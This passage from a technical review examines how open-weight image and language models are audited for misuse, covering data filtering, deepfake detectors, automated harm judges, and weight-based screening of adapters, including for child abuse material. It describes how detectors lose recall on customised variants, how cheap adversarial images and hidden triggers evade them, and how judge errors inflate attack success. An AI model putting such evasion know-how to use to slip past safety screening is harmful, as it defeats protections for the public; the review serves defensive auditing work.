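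A better detector would not solve the problem for open weights. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt produced the character. After the model was fine-tuned on 200 pictures, 87 of the 100 images it generated showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children from training data gives open-weight models no protection.

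This appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two studies removed different kinds of things. A model can learn what a character looks like from a few hundred pictures and combine it with everything else it can draw. Expertise in virology consists of many separate facts, and learning some of them does little to teach a model the others. O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction, suggesting that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text.

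Creţu and colleagues also propose that adapting an open-weight model to produce the forbidden content should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. A model that can be adapted in sixteen minutes falls far short of that standard.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability

Hacking skill may be even harder to filter out, because so much of it is ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more training. The company noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during this training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the training of the version meant for release.

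Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the material. In its test, a model gets the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and must produce a working exploit within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |

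Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal lowered it by only 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so removing material from the later training couldn't remove knowledge already in K3.

Moonshot defends the release in terms of marginal risk. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express) reports that the company aims not to push the absolute limit of hacking ability with open weights. Moonshot also says that closed models available for at least three months are still ahead. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's open-weight model was also ahead on Moonshot's own test. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.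 An 81% success rate at exploiting real flaws would exceed almost any absolute limit an auditor might set.

The choice of test can change how capable a model looks. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* lists scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro of 74.7 on the ExploitBench benchmark and 20.7 on ExploitGym. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and 42.4. An auditor could make K3.1 Pro look fairly weak by choosing ExploitGym, which is a good reason to fix the test as well as the limit in advance.

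The model's size is a bigger obstacle to casual users than the filtering. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes even after compression to 4 bits each. Hardly anyone can run a model that large at home, though a company or a criminal group could rent the hardware.

### What a failed attempt to elicit a capability proves

A low score after an attack can mean that the ability is missing or that the testers didn't know how to bring it out. As with refusals, the testers' best score is a lower bound on what someone could reach within the same budget. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower bound, and they think other attacks would likely work better.

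The bound is more credible when skilled people have tried several methods. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues also had gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and choose the best of several next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. They acknowledge that their training data was small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software, that their tools were basic, and that they didn't try adding the filtered-out documents back.

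A capable team can miss much of a model's potential, or at least leave it for later, as happened with Kimi K3. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own test, and K3.1 Pro, which the company built from K3 a few months later, scored 81.0%. ITHome reports that Moonshot also changed part of the model's architecture, so the extra training may not explain the whole rise. An auditor who had correctly certified in the summer that K3 was poor at writing exploits would still have underestimated what could be built from it.

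This also casts some doubt on the hacking half of the gpt-oss study. OpenAI trained its model narrowly on security puzzles, and its hacking improved little because most of its failures were general ones, such as poor time management. Moonshot trained K3 on hundreds of kinds of task, and its hacking improved along with its other abilities, even when the security tasks were left out. For some models, the most effective way to produce a dangerous variant may be to train the model to be better at work in general. Moonshot hasn't published the cost of that training, so it's unclear whether an attacker with a few million dollars could do the same.

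Better tools can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Someone can connect a model downloaded today to next year's search engine or agent software, or have it work alongside a stronger model. The budget claim as defined so far doesn't cover this, because it includes only changes to the weights. Browsing helped gpt-oss in biology but barely helped in hacking, where 74% of the time the model did not try to browse. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool that made no difference in one area will make none in another. A claim that a capability is missing has to state which tools the testers gave the model.

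## Detectors of harmful or AI-generated outputs

Many of the tests described so far need someone to decide which outputs are harmful. People can't review hundreds of thousands of answers and images, so auditors usually leave the decision to a misuse detector, a classifier that flags outputs as harmful or AI-generated. (Some misuse detectors read a model's weights instead of its outputs.)

Detectors can serve two purposes in an audit. The certificate may list as a safeguard that platforms can recognise the certified model's images as fakes, usually with a detector of AI-generated images. The auditor may also use a detector, usually a classifier of harmful content, to count how many of the model's outputs are harmful. Both kinds of detector learn from examples and can fail on outputs that differ from those examples. When they fail, platforms miss fakes and the auditor gets a wrong harmful-response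 rate.

A social network can run a detector on its own computers, where the person who made the image can't switch it off as they could an output filter. But the detector acts only after the model has produced the image, so it doesn't lower the model's harmful-response rate, and it never checks images that people share privately. A claim that platforms can catch the fakes is therefore not a claim of misuse resistance, and it needs its own criterion. For example, the auditor might assert that a named detector catches at least 90% of the images from any variant made within the attacker budget (its recall), while wrongly flagging at most 1% of real images (its false positive rate).

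### Detectors lose recall on customised models

*An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2024) is the first large study of this problem. It covers eight published detectors, all of which had done very well in their developers' own tests. One handles only faces, so the test on general images used the other seven.

To make the test fair, Abdullah and colleagues retrained the detectors on up to 16,000 images, half of them real and half generated by Realistic Vision v1.4, a popular fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the captions of the real images as prompts for the fakes so that both halves showed similar subjects. A detector trained on real cars and fake faces could learn to tell cars from faces instead of real images from fake ones. They suspect that mismatched subjects and poor-quality fakes explain why UnivCLIP, one of the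 seven detectors, scored so well in its original tests.

Abdullah and colleagues then chose 16 other variants that users had made from Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight of them adapters and eight full fine-tunes, and generated 1,000 images with each. These variants adjust properties such as brightness, sharpness, skin texture and realism. The researchers checked that the images still matched their prompts (an average score of 0.81, against 0.82 for Realistic Vision) and that their quality had not dropped. Mismatched or low-quality images were therefore unlikely to explain a fall in detection.

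They measured that fall as a relative loss of recall:

ΔR = (R1 − R2) / R1

R1 is the detector's recall on Realistic Vision images, and R2 is its recall on a variant's images. Averaged over the 16 variants, the loss ranged from 19.69% for the best detector to 53.92% for the worst.

UnivCLIP relies on CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on 400 million captioned images. It caught 93.9% of the Realistic Vision fakes, but its recall on the adapters was only about 54%, a relative drop of 42.66%. The share of fakes it missed therefore rose from one in 16 to almost half.

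| Detector | What it uses | Recall on Realistic Vision | Average loss on adapters | Recall on adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Frequency patterns | 88.8% | 19.69% | 71% |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP's image features | 93.9% | 42.66% | 54% |
| DE-FAKE | CLIP's image and caption features | 94.2% | 51.35% | 46% |

The three detectors built on convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, did worst over the full set of variants. One of them, Gram-Net, had caught 99.1% of the Realistic Vision fakes, the highest recall of the seven detectors. Its recall fell by at least 38% on the variants, to at most about 61%. An auditor who picked a detector by its score on the released model could easily pick a bad one for the variants.

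Recall also depended on the type of variant. UnivCLIP's average recall over all 16 variants was 68.56%, which implies about 83% on the full fine-tunes. Adapters were harder to detect, which is odd because they change far fewer weights. One possible explanation is that Realistic Vision is itself a full fine-tune for realism, like several of the eight full fine-tunes in the test.

These results probably understate the problem. Abdullah and colleagues deliberately left out variants that change the subject or style of the images, and loaded the adapters at half strength. All 16 variants also descend from a single base model.

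### Why frequency features held up best

The DCT detector uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of patterns, from broad gradients to pixel-level texture, and measures how strong each one is. Image generators leave slight irregularities in these measurements. Abdullah and colleagues averaged the measurements over 1,000 images of each kind and found irregularities like those in the training fakes in the variants' images, but not in the real images.

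Customising a model probably changes the content of its images more than how it turns its internal representation into pixels. The adapters in this study change only the layers that connect the image to the prompt. Traces from the unchanged parts can survive in every variant of the same base model.

They are also fairly easy to remove on purpose. In a separate test with face images from another type of generator, Abdullah and colleagues produced fakes designed to evade detection. The DCT detector, which had been the best on ordinary variants, was one of the worst on these fakes, losing up to 88.35% of its recall, while UnivCLIP lost at most 12.47%. About 840 evasive images cost $10 in computing. Retraining on such images reduced Gram-Net's loss from 47.20% to 3.43%, even after the simulated attacker adapted, but Abdullah and colleagues warn that a different adaptation might still succeed.

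Combining detectors can help when each one misses different fakes. Abdullah and colleagues flagged an image if either DCT or UnivCLIP classified it as fake, which raised average recall on the 16 variants from 71.32%, for DCT alone, to 89.95%. But only 82.97% of the flagged images were fake. The test set had equal numbers of real and fake images, so the pair wrongly flagged about 18% of the real ones.

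Real images greatly outnumber fakes on many platforms, so even a much lower false positive rate causes problems. If 100 of 10,000 uploaded images were fake, the combined detector would catch about 90 of them but also flag about 1,800 real images. Only about one in 21 flagged images would be fake.

### Training on thousands of generators

If detectors fail on variants absent from their training data, one obvious remedy is to train them on many more variants. For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. They downloaded 4,763 of the generators from Hugging Face, many of them customised versions of Stable Diffusion.

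One study kept the number of training images at 100,000 and varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333, to separate the effect of generator variety from the effect of more data. Detection of AI-generated images improved steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then levelled off. It improved even for types of generator that were not in the training set.

On 21 generators it had not trained on, Park and Owens's best detector reached a mean average precision of 0.987 and an accuracy of 89.2%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, and 1 is perfect. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off, the score above which the detector calls an image fake. The gap between the two figures suggests that the detector ranks images well for each generator but that one cut-off doesn't suit them all. An auditor can't adjust the cut-off for a variant that nobody has made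 yet, so accuracy is the more relevant figure, and at 89.2% the detector misclassifies about one image in nine. Park and Owens consider the error rates too high for many critical uses.

The result also provides little direct evidence about customised variants. The training set contains thousands of them, but the 21 test generators are mostly separate models, such as commercial services. At least three are adapters, but these speed up image generation and don't change its content or style.

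*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports much better results on the same 21 generators for a detector that its developers keep updating. The detector reached at least 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on fake images) for 18 of them. However, the developers ran the test themselves, and the generators were no longer new by 2026.

### Searching for a detector's weak spots

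*Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a detector on images from more generators still covers only scattered points in a much larger space of possible images. Its method, PROBE, uses a generator to search for realistic images that the detector mistakes for real ones, and retrains the detector on them.

PROBE raised average balanced accuracy over seven benchmarks by 14.6 points to 78.1% for a detector built on an older image model, and by 6.5 points to 93.9% for one built on a stronger model. The choice of images mattered more than the number. On five of the benchmarks, PROBE's images improved the detector built on the older model by 13.1 points, compared with 4.6 for extra images generated in the ordinary way from the same prompts.

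Cao and colleagues did test one customised variant, again Realistic Vision. Most other detectors did well on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but much worse on images that Realistic Vision made with the same prompts and settings, while PROBE did well on both. This agrees with Abdullah and colleagues' findings, but one variant is too few to say how PROBE would do on others.

PROBE's 93.9% average also hides poor detection of images from FLUX. The stronger PROBE detector scored 98.3% on images from SDXL but only 66.8% on images from FLUX, where guessing would score 50%. This matters for open-weight models because FLUX was the most common base for adapters in the AISI survey. A certificate that quoted only the average would badly mislead readers about how well platforms could catch images from FLUX variants.

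In *AdaptPrompt*, Jiang, Alam and colleagues (2026) adapt CLIP by training about 0.1% as many parameters as it contains. They report 92.72% accuracy across families of unseen generators. Their 25 test sets cover Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, but no models that users had customised.

*ViGText* (ALBarqawi, Nazzal and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Abdullah and colleagues. It used the same training data and 16 variants, and added eight adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its detector divides an image into a grid, and a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, comments on oddities in particular squares, such as inconsistent shadows. The detector then combines these comments with visual and frequency features. Its average F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged images that are fake), was 98.32%, compared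 with 72.45% for earlier detectors.

This suggests that the losses Abdullah and colleagues measured are not inevitable, even for variants of a newer base model. ALBarqawi and colleagues also attacked their own detector using knowledge of how it works, and its performance fell by less than 4%. They did not test an attack aimed at the image and the written comments together, and they compared their detector with only three others. None of the 24 variants was based on FLUX.

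### Performance on images from 2025 and 2026

A detector that works on known variants can become useless when a new generation of base models arrives. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors, as their developers had released them, on images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most were close to 50% accuracy, which is chance. One detector, AIDE, correctly passed 99.3% of the real images but caught only 0.1% of the fakes. Frequency features had done best on variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but two frequency-based detectors scored only 55.4% and 50.1% in this test.

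Other tests from 2026 had similar results. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), no detector caught more than 13.5% of modern AI images at a false positive rate of 5%. Five scored far below chance, tending to rate real images as more likely to be fake than the AI images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested ten visual detectors on images circulating online, many of them partly edited with AI or degraded by sharing. The detectors' recall was 21 to 70 percentage points lower than on standard benchmarks. General-purpose models did better on average but still caught only 51.85% of the AI images.

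Retraining fixes much of this. After Ding and colleagues retrained AIDE on 12,660 of their images, its accuracy rose to 87.1%. Half of those images were real, so each of the 26 generators contributed only about 240 fakes. Some detectors stayed below 60% even after retraining. Another detector, LTD, caught 97.8% of the fakes but also flagged 23.6% of the real images as fake.

The test images came from the same 26 generators as the retraining images, so these figures show that detectors can quickly learn to recognise images from generators whose output is available. This helps with popular public variants, because a detector's operator can download one and generate a few hundred examples. If someone keeps a variant private, the operator has nothing to train on until its images circulate and someone recognises them as fakes.

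### How scoring errors change the result

When a detector scores the audit itself, its errors go straight into the number on the certificate. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the scorer catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. If the model's true harmful-response rate is h, the auditor will on average measure

m = s·h + f·(1 − h)

Suppose an audit allows at most 1% of a model's outputs to be harmful, and the true rate is 0.5%. A scorer that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones gives a measured rate of about 2.4%, so the model fails although it is within the limit. If the true rate is instead 1.5%, and the scorer catches only half of the harmful outputs but flags no harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.75% and the model passes although it exceeds the limit.

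At such low rates, false alarms can easily outnumber real harms. An auditor who knew s and f exactly could solve the equation for h, but both can change from one variant to the next, as recall did in Abdullah and colleagues' study.

### Detector scores can overstate what image models do

*Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face with three methods for getting past safeguards. Scores based only on a detector substantially overstated the practical risk, because some flagged images did not match the prompt and others were visibly garbled. The paper therefore introduced a stricter measure that counts an unsafe image only if it matches the request and looks plausible.

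By this measure, many of the customised models stayed fairly safe even without a separate safeguard, so customising an image model does not always make it unsafe. But Han and colleagues also found high-risk models, including some that had looked harmless before testing. A user of one of these high-risk models would learn very little from an average over 200 models.

Whether the stricter measure is right depends on what the audit is meant to certify. A garbled picture is useless to someone who wants a convincing fake. But if a request for a violent scene produces sexual images of a real person instead, those images can still do harm. The auditor therefore has to state whether the certificate covers all harmful images or only those the user was trying to obtain.

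The definition of "unsafe" also varies with the scorer. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affects unsafe image generation, cautions that its rates of unsafe images come from automated classifiers and a working list of nine categories. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) reports that a detector that uses written reasons why each request is risky does much better than existing detectors.

One of the four classifiers in *No Safe Dose* is Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which also serves as an output filter. Using the same program to filter and to score would be a serious mistake in an audit. The filter would block every image it recognised as unsafe, and the scorer would pass everything the filter missed, so the measured rate of unsafe images would be close to zero whatever the true rate was. An auditor of an open-weight model should switch such filters off anyway, as *When Understanding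 Becomes a Risk* (2026) did when comparing unsafe image generation across seven models. A similar problem could remain if the developer had used the scorer to clean the training data, because the model might then produce mainly the kinds of unsafe image that the scorer misses.

### Automated judges of language-model harm

Automated judges of language models make similar errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges with human raters. The researchers attacked four open-weight models in five ways, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human ratings for 6,642 of the answers. One comparison used 2,746 answers, half of which the raters had judged harmful and half harmless. The researchers conclude that in tests of this kind the judges did, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip.

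People rated only answers that another automated judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out easy cases such as plain refusals, so the four judges are probably much more accurate over all answers than on the flagged ones. The flagged answers still matter most to an auditor, because they make up the reported harmful-response rate. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because people didn't rate the answers it hadn't flagged.

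Some attacks benefit more than others from a judge's mistakes. One of the five tries a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful answer would still produce about 10 false alarms, and the attack would appear to succeed.

This complicates the advice to report the worst result from many attacks, since that result may partly reflect the judge's largest error. TamperBench, for example, used StrongREJECT scores to choose among 40 versions of each attack. Averaging each score over many requests limits the effect of any single mistake, but the search could still have favoured versions whose style misled the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test models that had been through harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how large this effect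 would be. The auditor can guard against it by retesting the version that gave the worst result on new requests and having people check the answers.

A variant's writing style can also affect its score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that judges' accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer, and cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model fine-tuned to sound more polite could score as safer even if it gives out the same information. Comparing a released model with its variants is therefore less reliable than it looks, unless people have checked the judge on each one.

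The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge flags 60% of attacks as successful and people confirm half of those, the corrected rate is 30%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge missed.

Even the human raters judged only whether the model complied with a request, not whether its answer was correct. Their ratings suit a criterion about refusal, but a criterion about real danger would need experts to check the content, which costs far more.

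Checking for harmful answers that a judge missed takes a lot of human work when the permitted rate of harmful answers is low. In the earlier example of 2,000 answers, suppose the judge flagged 14 and people confirmed that all 14 were harmful. People then check 300 of the 1,986 unflagged answers at random and find none harmful. At 95% confidence, as many as 18 harmful answers could remain among the unflagged ones, which would bring the total to 32, or 1.6%. To show that the rate in this test is no higher than 1%, people would have to check about 700 unflagged answers and find none harmful. They would have to repeat this work for every variant whose style might affect the judge.

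## Screening variants from their weights without generating anything

An auditor who judges variants by their outputs has to prompt each one and check what it produces, which is feasible for a dozen variants but not for a platform with tens of thousands. Prompting can also miss what an adapter does, because many adapters respond to a trigger word that their makers may not disclose. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, collected the descriptions of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger word.

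Auditors can't test a model's outputs for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because generating it is illegal in the US for any purpose. Zewe writes in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that reports of AI-generated CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to over 1.5 million in 2025.

Several research groups have therefore tried to judge a variant from its weights, or from what those weights do inside the model. Most of this work concerns image adapters, which are convenient because the file contains only what its maker changed. The methods test whether someone specialised an adapter for a certain kind of content, which is a narrower question than whether the model can produce it. If the base model can already produce harmful images, a harmless adapter will pass the screening and its user can still generate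 them.

### Gaussian probing

Researchers at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety non-profit Thorn published a method called Gaussian probing in April 2026. Like ordinary image generation, it starts from random noise, but it uses no prompt and records the activity inside the network instead of a finished picture:

1. Load the adapter together with its base model.
2. Feed in m samples of random noise, and record the activations of chosen layers at each of T denoising steps.
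3. Average the activations over all the steps and samples.
4. Give the averages to a simple classifier trained on adapters whose content is known.

In symbols, the method describes an adapter Δ by

Ψ(Δ) = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(Δ, νᵢ)

where νᵢ is the i-th noise sample and hₜ is the list of activations at step t. The idea is that an adapter trained on one kind of picture shifts the activations in a characteristic way even when nobody asks for such a picture. Averaging over many samples removes most of the randomness. The MIT team used 30 steps and, in most tests, 512 or 1,024 noise samples.

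Vinith Suriyakumar, who led the work, told Zewe that the team never runs the model to the end, so it never generates images. But Africa and colleagues, who rebuilt the method for comparison, describe it as needing a full series of denoising steps. In a model like Stable Diffusion, those steps end in a compressed image that only needs decoding. An auditor should therefore establish where the process stops before using the method on a suspect adapter.

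The MIT team first tested the method on adapters it had trained itself, about 1,000 on harmless pictures and about 1,000 on adult sexual ones. It chose the training settings at random so that they couldn't be used to tell the classes apart. Gaussian probing separated the two classes almost perfectly, but so did a simpler classifier applied to a compressed version of the raw weights.

In a harder test, the team trained the classifier without one harmless and one sexual dataset, then evaluated it on adapters made from those two. The raw-weight classifier did better than Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX but worse on SDXL.

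A further test suggested that an adapter's raw weights partly reflect which dataset it was trained on. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, a raw-weight classifier could distinguish adapters trained on two different harmless datasets. Gaussian probing could barely do this, though it still distinguished harmless adapters from sexual ones. An auditor would want a method that detects harmful content regardless of the dataset, because the next harmful adapter will probably come from a dataset nobody has seen. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also picked up some dataset information.

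### A shortcut in the raw weights

With adapters from a real platform, the raw-weight classifier could use the size of the weight changes as another shortcut. The MIT team collected roughly 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, about half of them sexual. The sexual adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and their median learning rate was twice as high. Higher ranks and learning rates tend to produce larger weight changes, and a classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one given the raw weights.

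The team compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | AUROC on adapters as uploaded | AUROC after removing the size differences |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

Raw weights and Gaussian probing look equally good on the adapters as uploaded. An auditor who tested only those could choose a detector that mostly measures its targets' training habits, which they can change at any time. The drop for raw weights from 0.920 to 0.832 is uncertain, though, because the margin of error around the lower figure is ±0.095, so the range just includes 0.920. The results for Gaussian probing give no sign that it relied on size.

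### What perfect detection of 18, 34 and 74 adapters shows

The MIT team then tested Gaussian probing on adapters that people had specialised for CSAM. The team had access to these through authorised organisations and neither held nor generated any abuse images. It compared them with harmless adapters and adult sexual adapters from Civitai. Gaussian probing identified every abuse-specialised adapter for all three base models, whereas the raw-weight classifier performed poorly with so few examples.

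Zewe describes this result as 100% accuracy in identifying such adapters. More precisely, it is 100% recall, because the classifier also flagged some other adapters by mistake. The samples were small too. If the cases are independent, the same calculation as for clean variants gives a 95% lower limit on the recall r of a detector that catches all n adapters:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

| Base model | Abuse-specialised adapters tested | Caught | 95% lower limit on recall |
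|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

So the Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is compatible with a detector that misses about one harmful adapter in seven. If a few people made many of the adapters, or trained them on the same pictures, the result is compatible with an even higher miss rate. The team reasonably doesn't disclose where the adapters came from, because this could help people find them, but outsiders therefore can't check how varied they were.

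The FLUX result is also based on only four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the other two base models. The team used fewer because of computing and security constraints.

The published false positive rates are not entirely consistent. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the classifier labelled fewer than 1% of harmless adapters as abuse-specialised. For FLUX, the main text gives 4.21% for harmless adapters and 1.90% for adult sexual ones, and reports these rates as the highest of any base model. The caption of the accompanying figure gives 2% to 4% for adult sexual adapters, without saying which base model had which rate. If another base model reached 4%, FLUX didn't have the highest rate for that group. The two FLUX figures may instead be swapped in the text. An auditor should probably plan for a rate of up to about 4% until the discrepancy is resolved.

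Even the correct figures would be hard to interpret. The MIT team points out that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on abuse images, in which case the flags would be right. Nobody can settle this by generating pictures. The team treats the results as evidence that the classes are separable in its data and does not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

### Reading the strongest direction of an update

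The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a method in July 2026 that doesn't run the model at all. An adapter's correction to a weight matrix, ΔW = BA, can always be written as a sum of simple parts, with the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the layer receives an input x, the first part adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ to its output. The direction v₁ determines which inputs cause the change, σ₁ sets its strength, and u₁ sets its direction in the output. Africa and colleagues reasoned that u₁ should reveal the subject of the training pictures. An uploader who picks a different trigger word mainly changes v₁, and one who rescales the adapter changes only σ₁.

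For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a simple classifier learned to recognise the subject from a list of 12,480 numbers, made by joining the u₁ vectors of 16 matrices in the layers that connect the picture to the prompt. This takes only ordinary linear algebra, so a host could run it on uploads without a graphics card.

The institute's first test used 957 adapters trained on seven kinds of harmless subject, such as birds, scenes and faces. The classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.976 at telling each kind from the rest. In a comparison of features on the same adapters, u₁ scored 0.979, the size of the weight change alone scored 0.850, and v₁ scored 0.822. The gap between u₁ and v₁ supports the idea that what an adapter adds is more informative than what triggers it.

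A classifier with an AUROC this high can still make many wrong decisions. When it had to pick one of the seven subjects, it was right about 76% of the time, averaged over the subjects. It mostly confused similar subjects, such as birds and other animals.

On a shared set of 860 adapters, u₁ alone classified about 74% correctly by this measure, Gaussian probing 82%, and the two combined 88% to 90%. The two methods therefore make partly different mistakes, so a host has some reason to run both.

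### Age as a stand-in for the real target

Africa and colleagues didn't train or test their detector on any abuse-specialised adapter. As a legal substitute, they trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces that looked like children, youths or adults, and the classifier told the three groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task.

All the faces came from one collection, so the detector couldn't succeed by telling collections apart. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how well it would recognise children in pictures from elsewhere. The paper's bird experiment suggests that the source matters. A bird detector scored 0.957 when its training included birds from both available collections, but only 0.77 or 0.85 on birds from a collection it hadn't seen.

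A useful detector should also avoid confident predictions for adapters that have nothing to do with age. Africa and colleagues tested theirs on 627 adapters trained on unrelated harmless content. The highest class probability averaged 0.367, compared with 0.333 if all three classes were equally likely. No adapter got a probability above 0.7 for any age group. If the adapters can be treated as independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate of confident false flags is about 0.5%.

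That limit applies only to unrelated content such as textures and landscapes. Adapters that involve children but no abuse would be harder for a host to screen. Because the detector was trained only to detect age, an adapter trained on ordinary family photographs should set it off just as an abusive one would. A host would also need evidence of sexual content. Africa and colleagues didn't test whether their method can recognise adapters that combine children with sexual content, and they say that success on harmless substitutes doesn't guarantee that it can.

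Some results do suggest that the detector responds to age by degrees. The researchers trained 270 more adapters on mixtures of child and adult faces that were 10% to 90% children. The detector's probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of children and reached the midpoint when that share was around 55%. A host that flagged only adapters above the midpoint would therefore tend to miss those trained mostly on adult faces, and a harmful adapter could easily be among them.

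### Hidden training and deliberate evasion

An uploader may try to make an adapter look harmless unless someone types a secret trigger. To simulate this, Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that learned age only behind a trigger, plus 60 matched adapters that learned it openly. The AUROC was 1.00 for the open adapters and 0.83 for the hidden ones. Among the hidden adapters, children were the easiest group to recognise, at 0.96, and youths the hardest, at 0.68.

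The paper compares its AUROC of 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which makes the result look better than it is. Guessing picks the right class one time in three, but it gives an AUROC of 0.5, as the paper's own control tests confirm. The detector still did much better than chance, but the classifier seems to have been trained on adapters with the same kind of hidden trigger, and a host wouldn't normally have such examples.

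The detector withstood several simple changes to the adapter file. Storing the weights at 4 bits reduced the AUROC for age from 0.992 to 0.990, and the heaviest random noise tested reduced it to 0.971. But the institute found two other evasion techniques that were moderately effective and withheld the details. That was probably the right choice, but it means outside auditors cannot measure how much these techniques reduce the detector's recall.

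Both methods have to examine the part of the model that the adapter changed. An adapter can change the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, as well as the part that draws the picture. The MIT team found that on Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes of the drawing part alone missed every adapter that changed only the text encoder. Adding probes of the text encoder raised recall by 28 percentage points. The u₁ method hasn't been tested on text encoders. About half of the adapters with detailed training records in the institute's survey changed the text encoder, though most of these probably changed the drawing part as well.

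A detector is also specific to its base model. Africa and colleagues trained separate detectors for SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, whose AUROCs for age were 0.987 and 0.978. They report no separate results for adapters made for Illustrious or Pony, the two model families used to build most of the harmful-service models whose base is known.

*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, a proposal from February 2026, would combine several such signals, including the weights and the model's internal behaviour. It leaves controlled experiments to future work.

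### Checking for a concept the auditor can name

Yuan and colleagues' method, which they call concept auditing, tests whether an adapter has learned a particular person, character or other concept. It starts from a few example pictures of that concept. The auditor adds known noise to each picture and asks the model to predict the noise, once with the adapter and once without. If ε is the true noise, ε₁ the prediction with the adapter and ε₀ the prediction without it, the method measures

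‖ε₁ − ε‖² − ‖ε₀ − ε‖²

This difference should be lower for pictures of something the adapter has learned than for unrelated pictures. The researchers measure it at many noise levels. At the noisiest levels, where prompts have the most influence, they leave out the adapter's changes to the layers that process the prompt, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger word. A separate program is trained on the differences for unrelated pictures and flags any concept whose differences don't fit that pattern.

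Yuan and colleagues tested this on 690 adapters from Civitai, trained on celebrities or on characters and objects from cartoons, video games and films. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for films to 96.9% for cartoons. For celebrities, the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%. Many errors involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from the same film.

In a separate test on adapters the researchers had trained themselves, the method was right 92% of the time for celebrities. The best alternative, which searched for a revealing prompt and classified the resulting images, was right 75% of the time. Once the unrelated pictures had been processed, the method took about 54 seconds to check one celebrity, compared with more than 19 minutes for the alternative.

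This method could suit a host that wants to enforce a ban on adapters that generate images of a particular actor. It doesn't suit screening for CSAM, because the auditor would need abuse images as examples. The results also may not hold if uploaders try to evade the check, although the method still worked when the researchers used unrelated trigger words.

### Finding a concept nobody disclosed

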